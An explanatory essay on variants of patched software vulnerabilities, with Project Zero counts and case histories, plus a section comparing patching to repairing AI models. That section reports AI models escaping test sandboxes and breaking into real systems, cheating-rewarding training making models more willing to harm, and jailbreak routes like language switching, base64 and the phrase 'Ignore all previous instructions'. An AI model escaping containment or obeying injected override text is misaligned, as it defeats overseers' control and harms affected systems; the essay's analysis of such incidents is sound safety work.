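# Variants of patched software vulnerabilities, and what they teach about fixing AI models

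## Patches, variants and the repair of learned models

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. Security flaws often have variants, or closely related flaws, because a programmer may repeat a mistake elsewhere and because a single mistake can leave several ways in. A company that fixes one flaw may therefore leave its variants open, and attackers often find them. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) lists 41 flaws that came to light in 2022 because attackers were already using them, and 17 of those were variants of flaws already public.

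Developers who repair AI models face a harder version of the same question. They see a model do something harmful and change something, and the model stops doing it in the cases they check. It is much harder to find out what the model will do in cases nobody has tried.

### A flaw in a ticket form

Suppose a theatre sells tickets online at £20 each. The order page has one box for adult tickets and one for child tickets, and the program multiplies the number of tickets by the price and charges the customer's card. A customer types −1 in the adult box, and the site pays £20 to the customer's card.

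The site has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weak procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities.) If a thief writes a script that orders −50 tickets and collects £1,000 each time, the script is an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) define a *zero-day* as a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. They track zero-days for Google and counted 90 in 2025. NIST's entry *Zero-Day Attack* instead requires that the vulnerability was previously unknown. If a company has known about a flaw for weeks without patching it and someone then exploits it, the flaw is a zero-day under Google's definition but, on a plain reading, not under NIST's.

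An honest customer writes in, "I typed −1 and you paid me." The −1 is a *proof of concept*, an input that a reporter supplies to show that a vulnerability is real. A hurried programmer adds a line that rejects orders for −1 tickets. The customer tries −1 again and gets an error message, so the fix seems to work, but an order for −2 tickets still triggers a payment.

The −2 order works because the programmer left the *root cause* in place, which is the mistake in the code that makes every route to the vulnerability possible. Here, the program does arithmetic with a number that a stranger typed and never checks whether the number makes sense. A *variant* is a vulnerability that shares its root cause, or its pattern of mistake, with an earlier one. The −2 order is about as close as a variant can be. A more distant one is on the theatre's gift-voucher page, where another programmer wrote the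 same unchecked multiplication. All the vulnerabilities caused by one kind of mistake form a *bug class*. In one notorious real class, programs keep using a piece of memory after they have freed it.

### How a fix fails

Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, sets two requirements for a patch. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone calls a patch correct if it "no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability", and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, so that it covers the variants too. A *complete* patch is both. On the ticket form, a patch that rejects only −1 is not correct, because the same box still pays out for −2. A patch that rejects every negative number on the order page is correct, but it is comprehensive only if the voucher page gets the same check.

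Fixes fail in four common ways. A patch can block only the route shown in the proof of concept, miss the same mistake in similar code, add a new bug, or be undone by a later change.

The hurried programmer's −1 blocks only the demonstrated route. In an overview of a conference talk, Stone (2022) described Windows and Chromium bugs where the patch closed the path the sample exploit took, and attackers reached the same flaw by another. For some variants, they only had to change a line or two of the old exploit. This happens partly because a report often identifies a single attack path, and the company patches that one first, as Qi, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, a study of 1,646 vulnerabilities that each had more than one patch. Time and incentives also matter. Schneier (2021), in *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities*, passes on Stone's suggestion that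 security teams are short of time and, if their priorities are wrong, check only the very specific flaw in front of them.

Large programs contain many near-copies of the same routine, or sibling code, and fixing one copy does not fix the others. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that needed the same small fix in three functions of a single file.

A patch can also be complete when it ships and fail years later. For example, a developer might rewrite the theatre's order page, see no purpose in the check on quantities, and remove it. The return of a fixed bug after a later change to the code is called a *regression*. Stone (2022) traced a Safari bug that developers fixed thoroughly in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed again in 2022 because attackers were using it. The terms "correct" and "comprehensive" don't cover regressions because they describe a patch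 only at release.

A patch can also introduce a new bug. If the theatre's programmer overcorrects and rejects any quantity below one, customers can no longer buy two adult tickets and no child tickets. Qi and colleagues found a very similar mistake in Linux, where a patch added a check that rejected most valid device names. Sometimes the new bug is itself a vulnerability, as with one Chrome patch that Stone describes.

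Google advises defenders who catch an exploit to find the root cause, look for the same bug elsewhere, work out which other paths reach it, and then compare the patch with the root cause to see whether the patch can be bypassed. Searching for vulnerabilities that resemble a known one is called *variant analysis*.

### What developers change when they repair a model

A *learned model* is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone writes out. Developers start with a very large set of numbers, called weights, run the model on examples, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to make the outputs they want more likely. Chatbots run on large language models, which are learned models that produce text. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out in *Securing AI* that because data shapes the model, rather than a programmer's logic, there is rarely a simple,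 local error to correct. A model usually has no single line that a programmer can identify as the source of an error, as the theatre's programmer can with the line that multiplies.

Suppose the theatre adds a chatbot to its site and allows it to issue refunds. A customer falsely tells the chatbot that the manager has approved a refund, and the chatbot issues it. *Model repair* is any change meant to stop an observed failure like this, and the theatre can choose from four kinds.

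Developers can also train the model further. They collect conversations in which customers claim approvals they never received, pair each with the right reply, and adjust the model's weights until it produces such replies. This is the only one of the four fixes that changes the weights. Its main attraction is that it may also work on wordings nobody collected. But because every conversation uses the same weights, it may also change how the model answers unrelated questions, such as those about wheelchair access.

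A developer can leave the chatbot's weights unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks wrong. A filter may be a few lines of ordinary code, but often it is a classifier, a second learned model with its own weights and blind spots.

A developer can change the instructions placed before every conversation, for example by adding "Never issue a refund on a customer's word." This changes no weights and hardly any code, since the code only passes the text to the model. Whether the model complies depends on its weights. Instructions are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone puts text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, attribute this to the lack of a strict boundary between the developer's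 text and the user's. By their account, the words "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

The theatre can also limit what the model can reach, either by removing the refund function or by capping refunds and having a clerk approve each payment. These are changes to ordinary code, and the idea of a complete patch applies almost unchanged, because a chatbot with no connection to the payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever the customer writes. But the limit can fail if the code that enforces it has a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a disclosure by OpenAI that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment.

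Anthropic also reported there that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Its response used all four kinds of repair. The company paused its riskier training environments and began reviewing them, partly because it had found that tasks which reward cheating make models more willing to do harm. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to state the limits of each exercise in the prompt as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. It also moved high-risk tests into more strongly isolated environments.

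Anthropic adds that containment and monitoring do not address why the models acted as they did. Like patches that block particular routes to a bug, they leave the root cause in place. Still, the incidents show how much can depend on such safeguards. Anthropic explained in its first account, in July 2026, that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release. Most of the restraint therefore had to come from the models' training, and it was not enough. Developers increasingly combine safeguards for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes combining them across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

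To learn whether a repair also fixed similar failures, developers need *held-out variants*, which are test cases that resemble the repaired failure but were not used to make the repair. If the theatre trained its chatbot on English messages about the manager, a held-out variant might be a message in Portuguese about the artistic director. Williams-King and colleagues list switching languages among the known ways round safety training, along with writing the request in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

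### Errors that may recur and errors that may not happen once

The theatre can tolerate an imperfect repair. When a customer finds a new story that works, the theatre loses £20, the loss shows up in the accounts, and the developers retrain the model on that story too. They don't have to foresee the next trick, as long as they notice it and retrain quickly enough to keep the losses small.

Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and so only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Let *T* be the number of decisions the system makes, *ρ* the largest loss any single decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions made before developers can retrain on what went wrong. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always acts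 as its developers would want, to at most the order of *ρk√T*.

The bound on total losses grows in proportion to *√T*, so the bound on the loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/*√T*. If *ρ* is £20 and *k* is 100 conversations, then, ignoring constant factors, the bound allows a loss of £2 per conversation after a million conversations and 20p after a hundred million.

The derivation adds up the loss from each decision, assuming all later ones go well, then applies a standard result about training in small steps. That result holds for convex loss functions, roughly those shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. Neural networks, the kind of learned model behind chatbots, do not have such loss functions, and Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect a similar bound for them. The argument also depends on developers being able to score decisions properly. If they cannot tell a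 bad refund from a good one, retraining will not help, and things can go badly wrong through many small steps that nobody understands.

Even granting all of that, the bound is useful only while *ρk*, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake. If *ρ* is catastrophic, the permitted loss exceeds everything at stake. Retraining cannot undo the first occurrence, and Christiano notes that a system able to seize resources or corrupt its own training might leave no chance to retrain. Developers then have to make a repair that covers related failures before they appear, using the few examples they already have.

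Transcripts may hold very few cases like the break-ins. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported searching roughly 481 million transcripts for more of them. The company found four incidents, comprising seven runs of the model, all in tests built by one outside partner. None was a catastrophe. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the reasoning behind the worst of them. It now tests for such incidents before release and acknowledges that its earlier tests had not anticipated them.

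In a simulated copy of that worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. That drop would be good progress on a low-stakes error, with another round of training to follow, but it is very little progress on an action that must never happen, because at 30% per try, ten independent tries would produce at least one harmful act about 97% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply to real systems, since the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

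Engineers have sometimes built ordinary software to this standard, but doing so is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in professional code, compared with 0.01 for a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year. The NASA program would therefore have about four bugs, where ordinary practice would leave at least 6,000, yet NASA has still lost missions because of software errors. For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, they recommend formal methods, which mathematically guarantee that a system stays within a specification that someone must first write. Christiano split the problem of making AI do what people want into a low-stakes part and a catastrophic part, and began with the low-stakes part because it was the one researchers knew how to define.

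## How many exploited zero-days were variants

Most of the evidence on how often attackers reuse old bugs comes from Google. Its Project Zero team has tracked zero-days since July 2014 and made its list public in May 2019. A vulnerability gets onto the list only if someone catches attackers using it and someone reports that publicly. Maddie Stone of Project Zero wrote the yearly reviews for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and an update in June 2022. Google published its review of 2022 in July 2023.

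### The counts for 2020, 2021 and 2022

The list for 2020 had 24 zero-days when Stone reviewed it. Six of them, a quarter, closely resembled vulnerabilities that were already public. They were in Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome, Windows, Safari and FreeType, a font library that Chrome uses. The Chrome bug came to light seven months after a researcher had reported nearly the same mistake, while the Safari bug resembled one that was almost six years old. In two cases, Internet Explorer and Windows, attackers had already exploited the earlier bug.

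Stone also names three exploited vulnerabilities, in Internet Explorer, Chrome and Windows, that the vendors did not fix properly once they knew about them. These can't be added to the six variants, because the Internet Explorer and Windows bugs are on both lists. Each was a variant of an older bug and then received an incomplete patch of its own.

The 2021 list was much longer, at 58. Stone wrote in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* that "Only two 0-days stood out as novel". Stone was asking whether anything about an attack was new to public research, including the type of bug, the part of the product it was in and the technique for exploiting it, so the other 56 were not necessarily variants of particular earlier bugs. Both of the novel ones belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One of them relied on an integer overflow, a very ordinary arithmetic mistake, but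 impressed Stone because the attackers had built a small working computer out of the logical operations in an image format.

Much of the similarity Stone found in 2021 was in the class of bug. Of the 58 zero-days, 39 corrupted memory, and 17 of those used memory after freeing it. Stone points out a few closer matches, such as a macOS bug that was "a pretty close variant" of one from 2020, but never totals them, so there is no variant share for 2021.

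By 15 June 2022, that year's list had 18 entries, and Stone judged at least nine of them to be variants of bugs that vendors had already patched. Four of the nine were variants of bugs that attackers had exploited in 2021. The often-repeated claim that half of zero-days are variants comes from this count, which covers less than six months. For the whole year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%.

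Google adds that "more than 20%" of the 2022 zero-days were variants of earlier ones that attackers had also exploited. Its table lists eight of these, seven with a predecessor from 2021 and one with a predecessor from 2020. Eight out of 41 is 19.5%, slightly less than Google states. The share is still well above that for 2020, which was two out of 24, or 8%, by the same count.

Google describes the variant share as having "continued to rise" since 2020, and offers four possible reasons:

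- defenders had become better at recognising a variant as a variant
- defenders had become better at catching attacks that use variants
- attackers were using more of them
- vendors were fixing bugs less thoroughly, which left more variants to find.

Google guesses that all four contributed. If better recognition or better detection explains most of the rise, variants may have been just as common in 2020 as in 2022, and the 2020 figure was too low. If vendors' fixes got worse, the rise reflects a real decline in patching. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations. They are also weak evidence that there was a rise at all, since four more variants in 2020 would have made the two years about equal.

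### The Zero Day Initiative's estimate

The other well-known number comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme owned by the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. Its spokesman Dustin Childs told IT Brew that 10% to 20% of the bugs it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches, and that patch quality had declined over the previous couple of years (Hurley, 2022).

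This is lower than Google's 41%, but the two figures measure different things. The Initiative buys bugs whether or not attackers have used them. Childs also counted only bugs that come from a bad patch, which excludes cases such as a programmer repeating an old mistake in another product. And researchers who sell bugs have good reason to study new patches. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches* (2022), an interview with Childs and his colleague Brian Gorenc, Gorenc said that researchers sometimes offered a way around a patch within hours of its release, since the changed code shows them where to look. The share of such bugs among the Initiative's purchases therefore depends partly on which code its sellers choose to study.

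The Initiative did act on the problem. It normally gives a vendor 120 days before it publishes a bug. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced shorter deadlines for bugs that exist because an earlier patch failed:

| Bug left by a failed patch | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most critical bugs, where the Initiative detects or expects attacks | 30 days |
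| Critical or high-severity bugs, where the patch gives some protection | 60 days |
| Less severe bugs, with no attacks expected soon | 90 days |

Gorenc expected this to help because vendors' fixes had come sooner after the Initiative cut its standard deadline from 180 days to 120. The announcement contains no percentage, so the 10–20% estimate rests on what Childs told a reporter. Gorenc expected about 1,700 disclosures in 2022. If the estimate held for those, bad patches would account for 170 to 340 of them.

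### Later reviews and revised totals

Google still counts zero-days, but its reviews no longer give the share that were variants. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, analyse the zero-days of 2023 by product, attacker and motive, but give no variant share. Charrier and colleagues give none for the 90 zero-days of 2025 either. The best-known figures therefore still date from 2020 to 2022. The Zero Day Initiative has no newer percentage, but Girnus (2025), in *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, calls narrow patching a prevalent problem in the industry and cites a Windows patch from November 2023 that attackers had bypassed by December.

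The yearly totals have changed since they were first published. Google bought the security firm Mandiant and merged Mandiant's list of zero-days with its own. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives a total of 106 zero-days for 2021, up from the 58 that Stone first reported. Smaller revisions followed as investigators found older attacks. The first counts for 2023 and later already use the merged data. The 2024 figure is from SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and the current 2022 figure is from *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws* (Paganini, 2025).

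| Year | Google's first yearly total | Latest total found |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | 63 |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | 90 |

The 2021 total of 106 may be out of date. Charrier and colleagues call the 2023 total of 100 a record high, which can be right only if Google has since lowered its 2021 total.

These revisions make the 41% share of variants for 2022 uncertain. When Google merged the lists, that year's count went from 41 zero-days to 62, and the 2023 review does not sort the 21 additions into variants and others. The share could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the additions was a variant, to 61%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but there is no particular reason to expect the same share of variants among the additions as among the original 41. Project Zero's list covered only the kinds of product that Project Zero researches,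 such as browsers and phones, while many of the attacks in the merged data were on business software.

### What counts as a variant

Deciding whether one bug is a variant of another takes judgement, and Stone acknowledges difficult cases. The 2020 Firefox bug is on the list because Mozilla said in its advisory that attackers had used it. Stone doubted this, because neither Stone nor Mozilla's engineers had found a way to trigger the bug without shutting down the program it was supposed to let attackers take over.

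The Safari bug was in font code that Apple and Microsoft had each copied from Adobe more than 20 years earlier and then developed separately. In 2014 a researcher reported to Microsoft that its copy mishandled a negative number, and in 2020 attackers used a very similar mistake in another part of Apple's copy. Stone thinks the Microsoft fix would have helped an attacker find the Safari bug, but says it is unclear whether anyone should have expected Apple to pick up a fix to Microsoft's code. A stricter count that drops the Firefox bug entirely and treats the Safari bug as unrelated gives four variants out of 23, or 17% rather than 25%.

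The 17 variants of 2022 are also a mixed group. At least two were regressions, including a Safari bug that was fixed in 2013 and returned when developers later undid the fix. A more thorough patch in 2013 would not have prevented that, although Stone, quoted by the security company Duo, says variants usually exist because of an incomplete patch. Another of the 17, in Firefox, is related to a crash that automated testing found and Mozilla fixed in 2021.

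Google's own labels have also changed. Stone's June 2022 table listed the "same bug in a different subsystem" of Linux as the relative of a bug in Google's Pixel phones. By July 2023, Google instead listed a 2021 zero-day in the driver for a graphics chip designed by Arm. It had also marked the predecessor of a bug in Confluence, a program for sharing documents at work, as exploited. These changes raised the number of Stone's original nine variants with an exploited predecessor from four to six.

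The sharpest criticism comes from *Let's Talk About 0-days* (Jericho, 2022), a draft for the blog of the security firm Flashpoint. It responds to a news headline that linked half of zero-day exploits to poor software fixes. Flashpoint's database keeps a flaw that a patch fails to fix in its original entry, even if the flaw gets a new CVE identifier, the public serial number for a vulnerability. Jericho checked the 222 zero-days on Project Zero's list at the time and found only five entries with more than one identifier, or about 2%.

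The test is too narrow to refute Google's figure. It finds only cases where the same flaw came back under a new identifier and Flashpoint's staff noticed. It misses the same mistake in neighbouring code, which is a large part of what Google means by a variant. It probably undercounts even the cases it is designed to find, since Stone's posts describe at least six exploited vulnerabilities that remained exploitable after a first patch and needed another under a new identifier. It also covers eight years of zero-days, while Google's figure covers half of one year.

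Jericho's complaint about the word "variant" is stronger. Google lists the 2022 Confluence bug as a variant of one from 2021, but judging by the public analyses, the two may share only a standard type of mistake, made on different pages of a website. If that is enough, then the 17 zero-days of 2021 that used freed memory were all variants of one another, and the word is of little use to a developer. Google's table shows which earlier bug each variant resembles, but not how similar the two had to be. Jericho would rather keep incomplete fixes separate from other variants. That would be an improvement, because it would distinguish mistakes in a patch from failures to look for similar bugs elsewhere.

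### Attacks that nobody caught

All these shares cover only the attacks that defenders noticed. In the review of 2019, Stone judged detection too poor for the data to support significant conclusions. More than half of that year's 20 zero-days were in Microsoft products, probably, Stone thought, because people had been building tools to catch attacks on Windows for longer than on anything else. Two teams, one at Google and one at Kaspersky, together found more than half of the year's total. The list had only one Android zero-day in more than five years, though Stone was sure from knowledge of the exploit trade that there had been others.

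Twice as many organisations and researchers reported zero-days in 2021 as in 2020. Stone attributed most of that year's increase in the total to better detection and more disclosure. Twelve of that year's 58 zero-days were listed only because Apple and the Android team at Google had begun to say in their advisories when attackers were using a bug.

Detection could inflate the observed share of variants. Defenders who have studied an exploit know what to look for, so they can more easily catch an attacker who reuses most of it than one who starts afresh. Stone asked in the 2021 review whether defenders kept seeing the same bug patterns because those were the ones they knew how to detect. If defenders were twice as likely to catch a variant as any other zero-day, the 17 variants and 24 others on the 2022 list would correspond to a true share of about 26%, not 41%. Nobody knows the real ratio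 of detection rates, but Stone's reading of public security research was that attackers do succeed with familiar kinds of bug most of the time.

Variants can also be undercounted, because recognising one requires knowing what caused the bug, and often nobody has publicly explained the cause. Jericho found a root-cause analysis for only 44 of the 222 zero-days on the list. Some of the rest may be variants that no one has recognised, which is presumably why Stone wrote "at least nine" in June 2022.

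### Could better patches have prevented these attacks?

Stone wrote in 2022 that at least half of that year's zero-days so far "could have been prevented" with more comprehensive patching and regression tests, which check that old fixes still work. The 2020 review made the more cautious claim that one in four "could potentially have been avoided". Both claims are most convincing if they are about particular exploits. The exploit that attackers used would have failed if the vendor had found and fixed the variant in time.

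Even a complete patch protects people only once it reaches their devices. Google describes a flaw in Arm's graphics driver that a researcher reported in July 2022. Arm released a fix in October, attackers were using the flaw by November, and Android did not include the fix until the following April. Google was unsure whether to count such cases as zero-days. Phone owners were exposed either way, and a more complete patch from Arm would not have helped them.

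More thorough patches might not have kept the victims safe, because attackers who lose one exploit can look for another. One group used four closely related Internet Explorer bugs in about a year, and Stone says that a thorough first fix would have made the attackers "work harder or find new 0-days". In later reviews, Google thought that stronger browser defences had helped to push attackers towards other parts of the device in 2022, and Stone, Semrau and Sadowski predicted that defenders' successes would lead to attacks on a wider range of products.

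The number of attacks that complete patches would prevent therefore depends on how much work the attackers' next-best option takes. The Internet Explorer group could make each new exploit with little work by reusing the same method and changing a few lines. Finding an unrelated bug means learning a new piece of software and often inventing a new technique. A well-funded spy agency might do that and attack the same people a few months later, while a group with less money might have to attack fewer people or stop. Google also reports that different attackers increasingly hold the same bugs, so one thorough fix may take an exploit away from several of them at once. I expect complete patching would prevent some of these attacks and delay many others, but the yearly counts aren't enough to estimate how many.

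The totals in later years would not settle it. Google points out that better security can raise the number of zero-days, because attackers need more of them to get the same access, and that the number can fall for bad reasons, such as when phishing works well enough that attackers don't need zero-days.

The 41% also doesn't measure how likely a new patch is to leave a variant behind. It is the share of variants among the few dozen bugs that attackers were caught using. To estimate how often patches fail, a developer would need to count failures across all the bugs that vendors patch, most of which never appear on Google's list.

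## Six bugs traced from first patch to variant

Google's list doesn't include what each earlier patch got wrong, but researchers have published enough about a few bugs to trace them from the original mistake through each patch. The six below come from Internet Explorer, Windows, Chrome, the FreeType font library, Safari and SharePoint.

### Internet Explorer and the untracked variables

JavaScript is the programming language of web pages. A running page constantly creates objects, such as lists and pieces of text, and soon stops using most of them. The garbage collector, part of the browser's JavaScript engine, finds objects that no variable refers to any more and frees their memory. This is safe only if the collector checks every variable.

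The garbage collector in JScript, Internet Explorer's older JavaScript engine, did not track every variable that a page could use to refer to an object. It could therefore free an object that the page could still reach. An attacker could then fill the freed memory with chosen data, which the engine treated as a genuine object. The known gaps were mostly in callbacks, which are functions that the page supplies and the engine runs partway through its own work. For example, a page that asks JScript to sort a list can supply the function that compares two items.

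Project Zero found this bug class first. According to *CVE-2019-1367* (Stone, Fratric and Lecigne, 2020), one of the team's researchers discovered several examples in January 2018 with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. The team published the fuzzer. In December 2018, Google caught an attacker using an example that the fuzzer could not have found because it did not yet cover the features involved.

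In September 2019 Google caught the same attacker using a second bug. This one used the numbered list of arguments that JScript passes to a sorting function. Microsoft issued a patch, but the proof of concept still worked, according to Stone's review of 2020. Project Zero then found that the same trick worked in another callback, which a page can supply to convert an object to text. Microsoft patched both problems in November 2019, and Google counts them together as the third exploited bug.

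The fourth bug came to light in January 2020. A JavaScript function can refer to its arguments by their position in a numbered list or by name. The November patch covered the list but not the names, which the attacker's new exploit used. Stone (2020), in *CVE-2020-0674*, counts three chances that the incomplete patches gave the attacker. Microsoft fixed the handling of names in February. In April it patched a fifth bug, in which the collector lost track of a temporary variable while JScript joined two pieces of text. Microsoft first listed that bug as exploited but withdrew the label the next day.

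Lecigne (2020), who worked at Google hunting for attacks, compared the exploits in a conference talk. Each was about 500 lines long, and they all used the same steps. For each new exploit, the attacker only had to find another variable that the garbage collector missed. Even the technique for taking over the freed memory came from one of Project Zero's public bug reports.

Defenders struggled to find variants before the attacker did. After the second exploit, Stone and her two co-authors searched by hand, trying to free the arguments in every callback they knew. They also ran a fuzzer on a copy of JScript modified to crash as soon as anything touched a freed variable. Their write-up lists only the text-conversion bug as a finding, so they seem to have missed the named arguments that the attacker was using within a few months.

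None of these patches removed the root cause. Stone and colleagues thought fixing the whole class of bugs would probably mean rewriting the garbage collector. They also suggested making the obsolete engine unavailable by default in Windows. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2020-1380* describes a later exploit that targeted Internet Explorer's newer engine. It came with a second exploit, for a Windows printing program, that had a similar history.

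### Windows and the printing messages

Internet Explorer ran web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, to limit what an attacker who took over a page could do to the rest of the computer. But the sandboxed process could send messages to splwow64, a Windows program that lets 32-bit applications use 64-bit printer drivers. Splwow64 had more permissions, so an attacker who took it over escaped the sandbox.

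One Windows function handles more than 60 kinds of message for splwow64. For some kinds, it copied data in memory using a source, destination and size taken from the message, so the sender could overwrite any memory in splwow64. Attackers exploited this in July 2019 with one kind of message. Microsoft patched the code for that kind, but the code for another kind, a few lines away, had the same bug.

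The Zero Day Initiative told Microsoft about the second bug, then published a brief notice on 19 May 2020 because its 120-day deadline had passed without a patch. Kaspersky, a security company, saw attackers using the bug the next day, and Microsoft released a patch on 9 June. Stone (2020), in *CVE-2020-0986*, calls the bug an "extremely trivial variant" of the 2019 one and thinks it would have been easy to find by reading the function. Kaspersky's researchers found it hard to believe that Microsoft's developers had missed it. They also thought that fixing a couple of copy operations would not have helped much, since almost every kind of message let the sender choose an address for splwow64 to write to.

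The June patch replaced the addresses in the message with offsets, which are distances from a known starting point. SecurityWeek quotes Stone's description of the change: "the attacker sent a pointer and now the attacker sends an offset." If the starting point is address 1,000, an attacker who wants to overwrite address 5,000 now sends 4,000. The change made exploitation a little more awkward, but the attacker still controlled all three details of the copy.

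The patch also changed how splwow64 checks that a message concerns a real printer. In September 2020, Kaspersky researchers who had analyzed the exploit wrote that Microsoft had fixed the bug and that it was safe to assume the whole class was properly mitigated. The same month, Project Zero sent Microsoft a working way to exploit the patched version. So even specialists who had studied this bug could mistake an incomplete patch for a complete one.

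In January 2021 Microsoft released a patch that allows a copy only if it reads from and writes to the message's own buffer, the block of memory set aside for that message. It no longer matters which kind of message the attacker sends, or whether it contains addresses or offsets.

### Chrome and the infinite loop counter

Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, speeds up functions that run often by compiling them into machine code. To save work, it calculates what values each variable can take. For example, if V8 calculates that a function will only use positions inside a three-item list, it can leave out the check that each position is valid. If the calculation is wrong, a web page may be able to read or overwrite memory beyond the end of the list.

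The bug was in how V8 calculated the range of values a loop counter could take. A loop typically starts its counter at some value and adds a step each time round until the counter reaches a limit. V8 calculated the range from the start, step and limit, using a method that works only for whole numbers. But V8 counts plus and minus infinity as whole numbers, and in JavaScript their sum is a special value called NaN, for "not a number". If a loop started at minus infinity and added plus infinity, the counter became NaN, which was outside the range V8 had calculated.

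The researchers Soyeon Park and Wen Xu found the bug with a fuzzer and reported it in November 2019. Their proof of concept could only crash the browser, so V8's engineers first rated the bug low severity, then raised the rating after an internal discussion. Chrome's developers did not know that an attacker already had a full exploit. They had already patched the bug when Glazunov (2021), a member of Project Zero, obtained that exploit and decided to examine the patch.

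The first patch tested whether adding the step to the starting value could give NaN, and if so, V8 used a more cautious method. This check was sufficient only if NaN could appear on the first addition and no later one, but code inside the loop can change the step. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and the step is minus infinity. After one round the counter is minus infinity, which V8 allows. The page then changes the step to plus infinity, and the next addition gives NaN. The check did not catch this because 0 plus either infinity is never NaN. Changing a couple of lines was enough to make the attacker's exploit work again. Park and Xu's proof of concept also changed the step inside the loop, so the report that led to the patch already contained a counterexample to the patch's assumption.

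Chrome's stricter second patch, which followed Glazunov's report in February 2020, stopped V8 from using the risky method if the step could ever be infinite. This prevented an infinite counter from becoming NaN, because adding a finite step to infinity cannot produce NaN. But the patch also moved a shortcut, used when the step is always zero, ahead of the check that the starting value is a whole number. The shortcut needs that check because it assumes that the counter keeps the type of its starting value. In JavaScript, subtracting zero from the text "30" gives the number 30, so V8 could now treat a number as text. Glazunov showed that this new mistake was exploitable too.

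The defences around the bug had a similar weakness. V8's team had already blocked the usual way of exploiting miscalculated ranges, so the attacker instead created a list with room for 13 items and a negative length, which V8's later checks treated as an enormous length. The second patch blocked that technique. Glazunov then turned to a public blog post that explained how to get round the original defence, and found this much easier than expected.

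V8's engineers removed the shortcut in a third patch and strengthened the defences again. They also built a verifier that compares the type calculated for a loop counter with the result of the more cautious method. This check doesn't require anyone to anticipate cases such as infinity or text that turns into a number.

### FreeType and the shortened numbers

Some fonts that Chrome displays with FreeType contain PNG images. To load an image, FreeType calculates the memory required, allocates it and copies in the pixels.

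In November 2014 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero reported that, for very large pictures, the result of this calculation could be too large for the variable that held it. It would then wrap round to a small number, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero, and FreeType would set aside too little memory and write pixels past the end of it. To fix this, FreeType's developers added a check that rejected any picture more than 32,767 pixels wide or high.

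FreeType applied this limit too late to catch every oversized picture. A PNG file stores the picture's width as a 32-bit number, which can be as large as about 4.3 billion. FreeType first copied the width into a 16-bit variable, which can hold at most 65,535, and the higher bits were lost. A width of 65,546, for example, became 10. That passed the check, and FreeType set aside memory for rows of 10 pixels. It then used the original width to copy the pixels, and tried to write 65,546 in each row.

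In October 2020, Project Zero discovered that attackers were using this bug in campaigns against iPhone, Android and Windows users. FreeType's maintainer fixed it by moving the check up a few lines, so that it tests the width and height in the file before the code shortens them (Lemberg (2020), in *[sfnt] Fix heap buffer overflow (#59308)*). According to Stone, a check there in 2014 would have prevented both bugs.

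The official record of the first bug may help explain how the developers missed this. NVD's *CVE-2014-9665 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw as a failure to restrict the picture's "rows and pitch" (the pitch is the length of a row in memory). FreeType calculates both numbers after reading the file, so a patch can limit them as the description implies without checking what the file contains.

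The 2020 patch covers every PNG image this function processes, but FreeType also mishandles numbers elsewhere. In 2025 Facebook warned of a FreeType bug that attackers might already have used. According to SecurityWeek, the library converted a 16-bit number to a longer type and added a fixed amount, which made the number wrap round and left the buffer too small. *Project Zero discloses 4 bugs in FreeType* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists four more bugs, all reported by Jurczyk. In two of them, FreeType counts the parts of a letter with a 16-bit counter that fails if there are more than 32,767.

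These later bugs count against the 2020 patch only if "variant" is defined broadly. They involve different features of a font and need different fixes. But they come from the same habit of storing a number from a file in a variable that may be too small for it, and searching the code for that habit in 2014 or 2020 might have found some of them.

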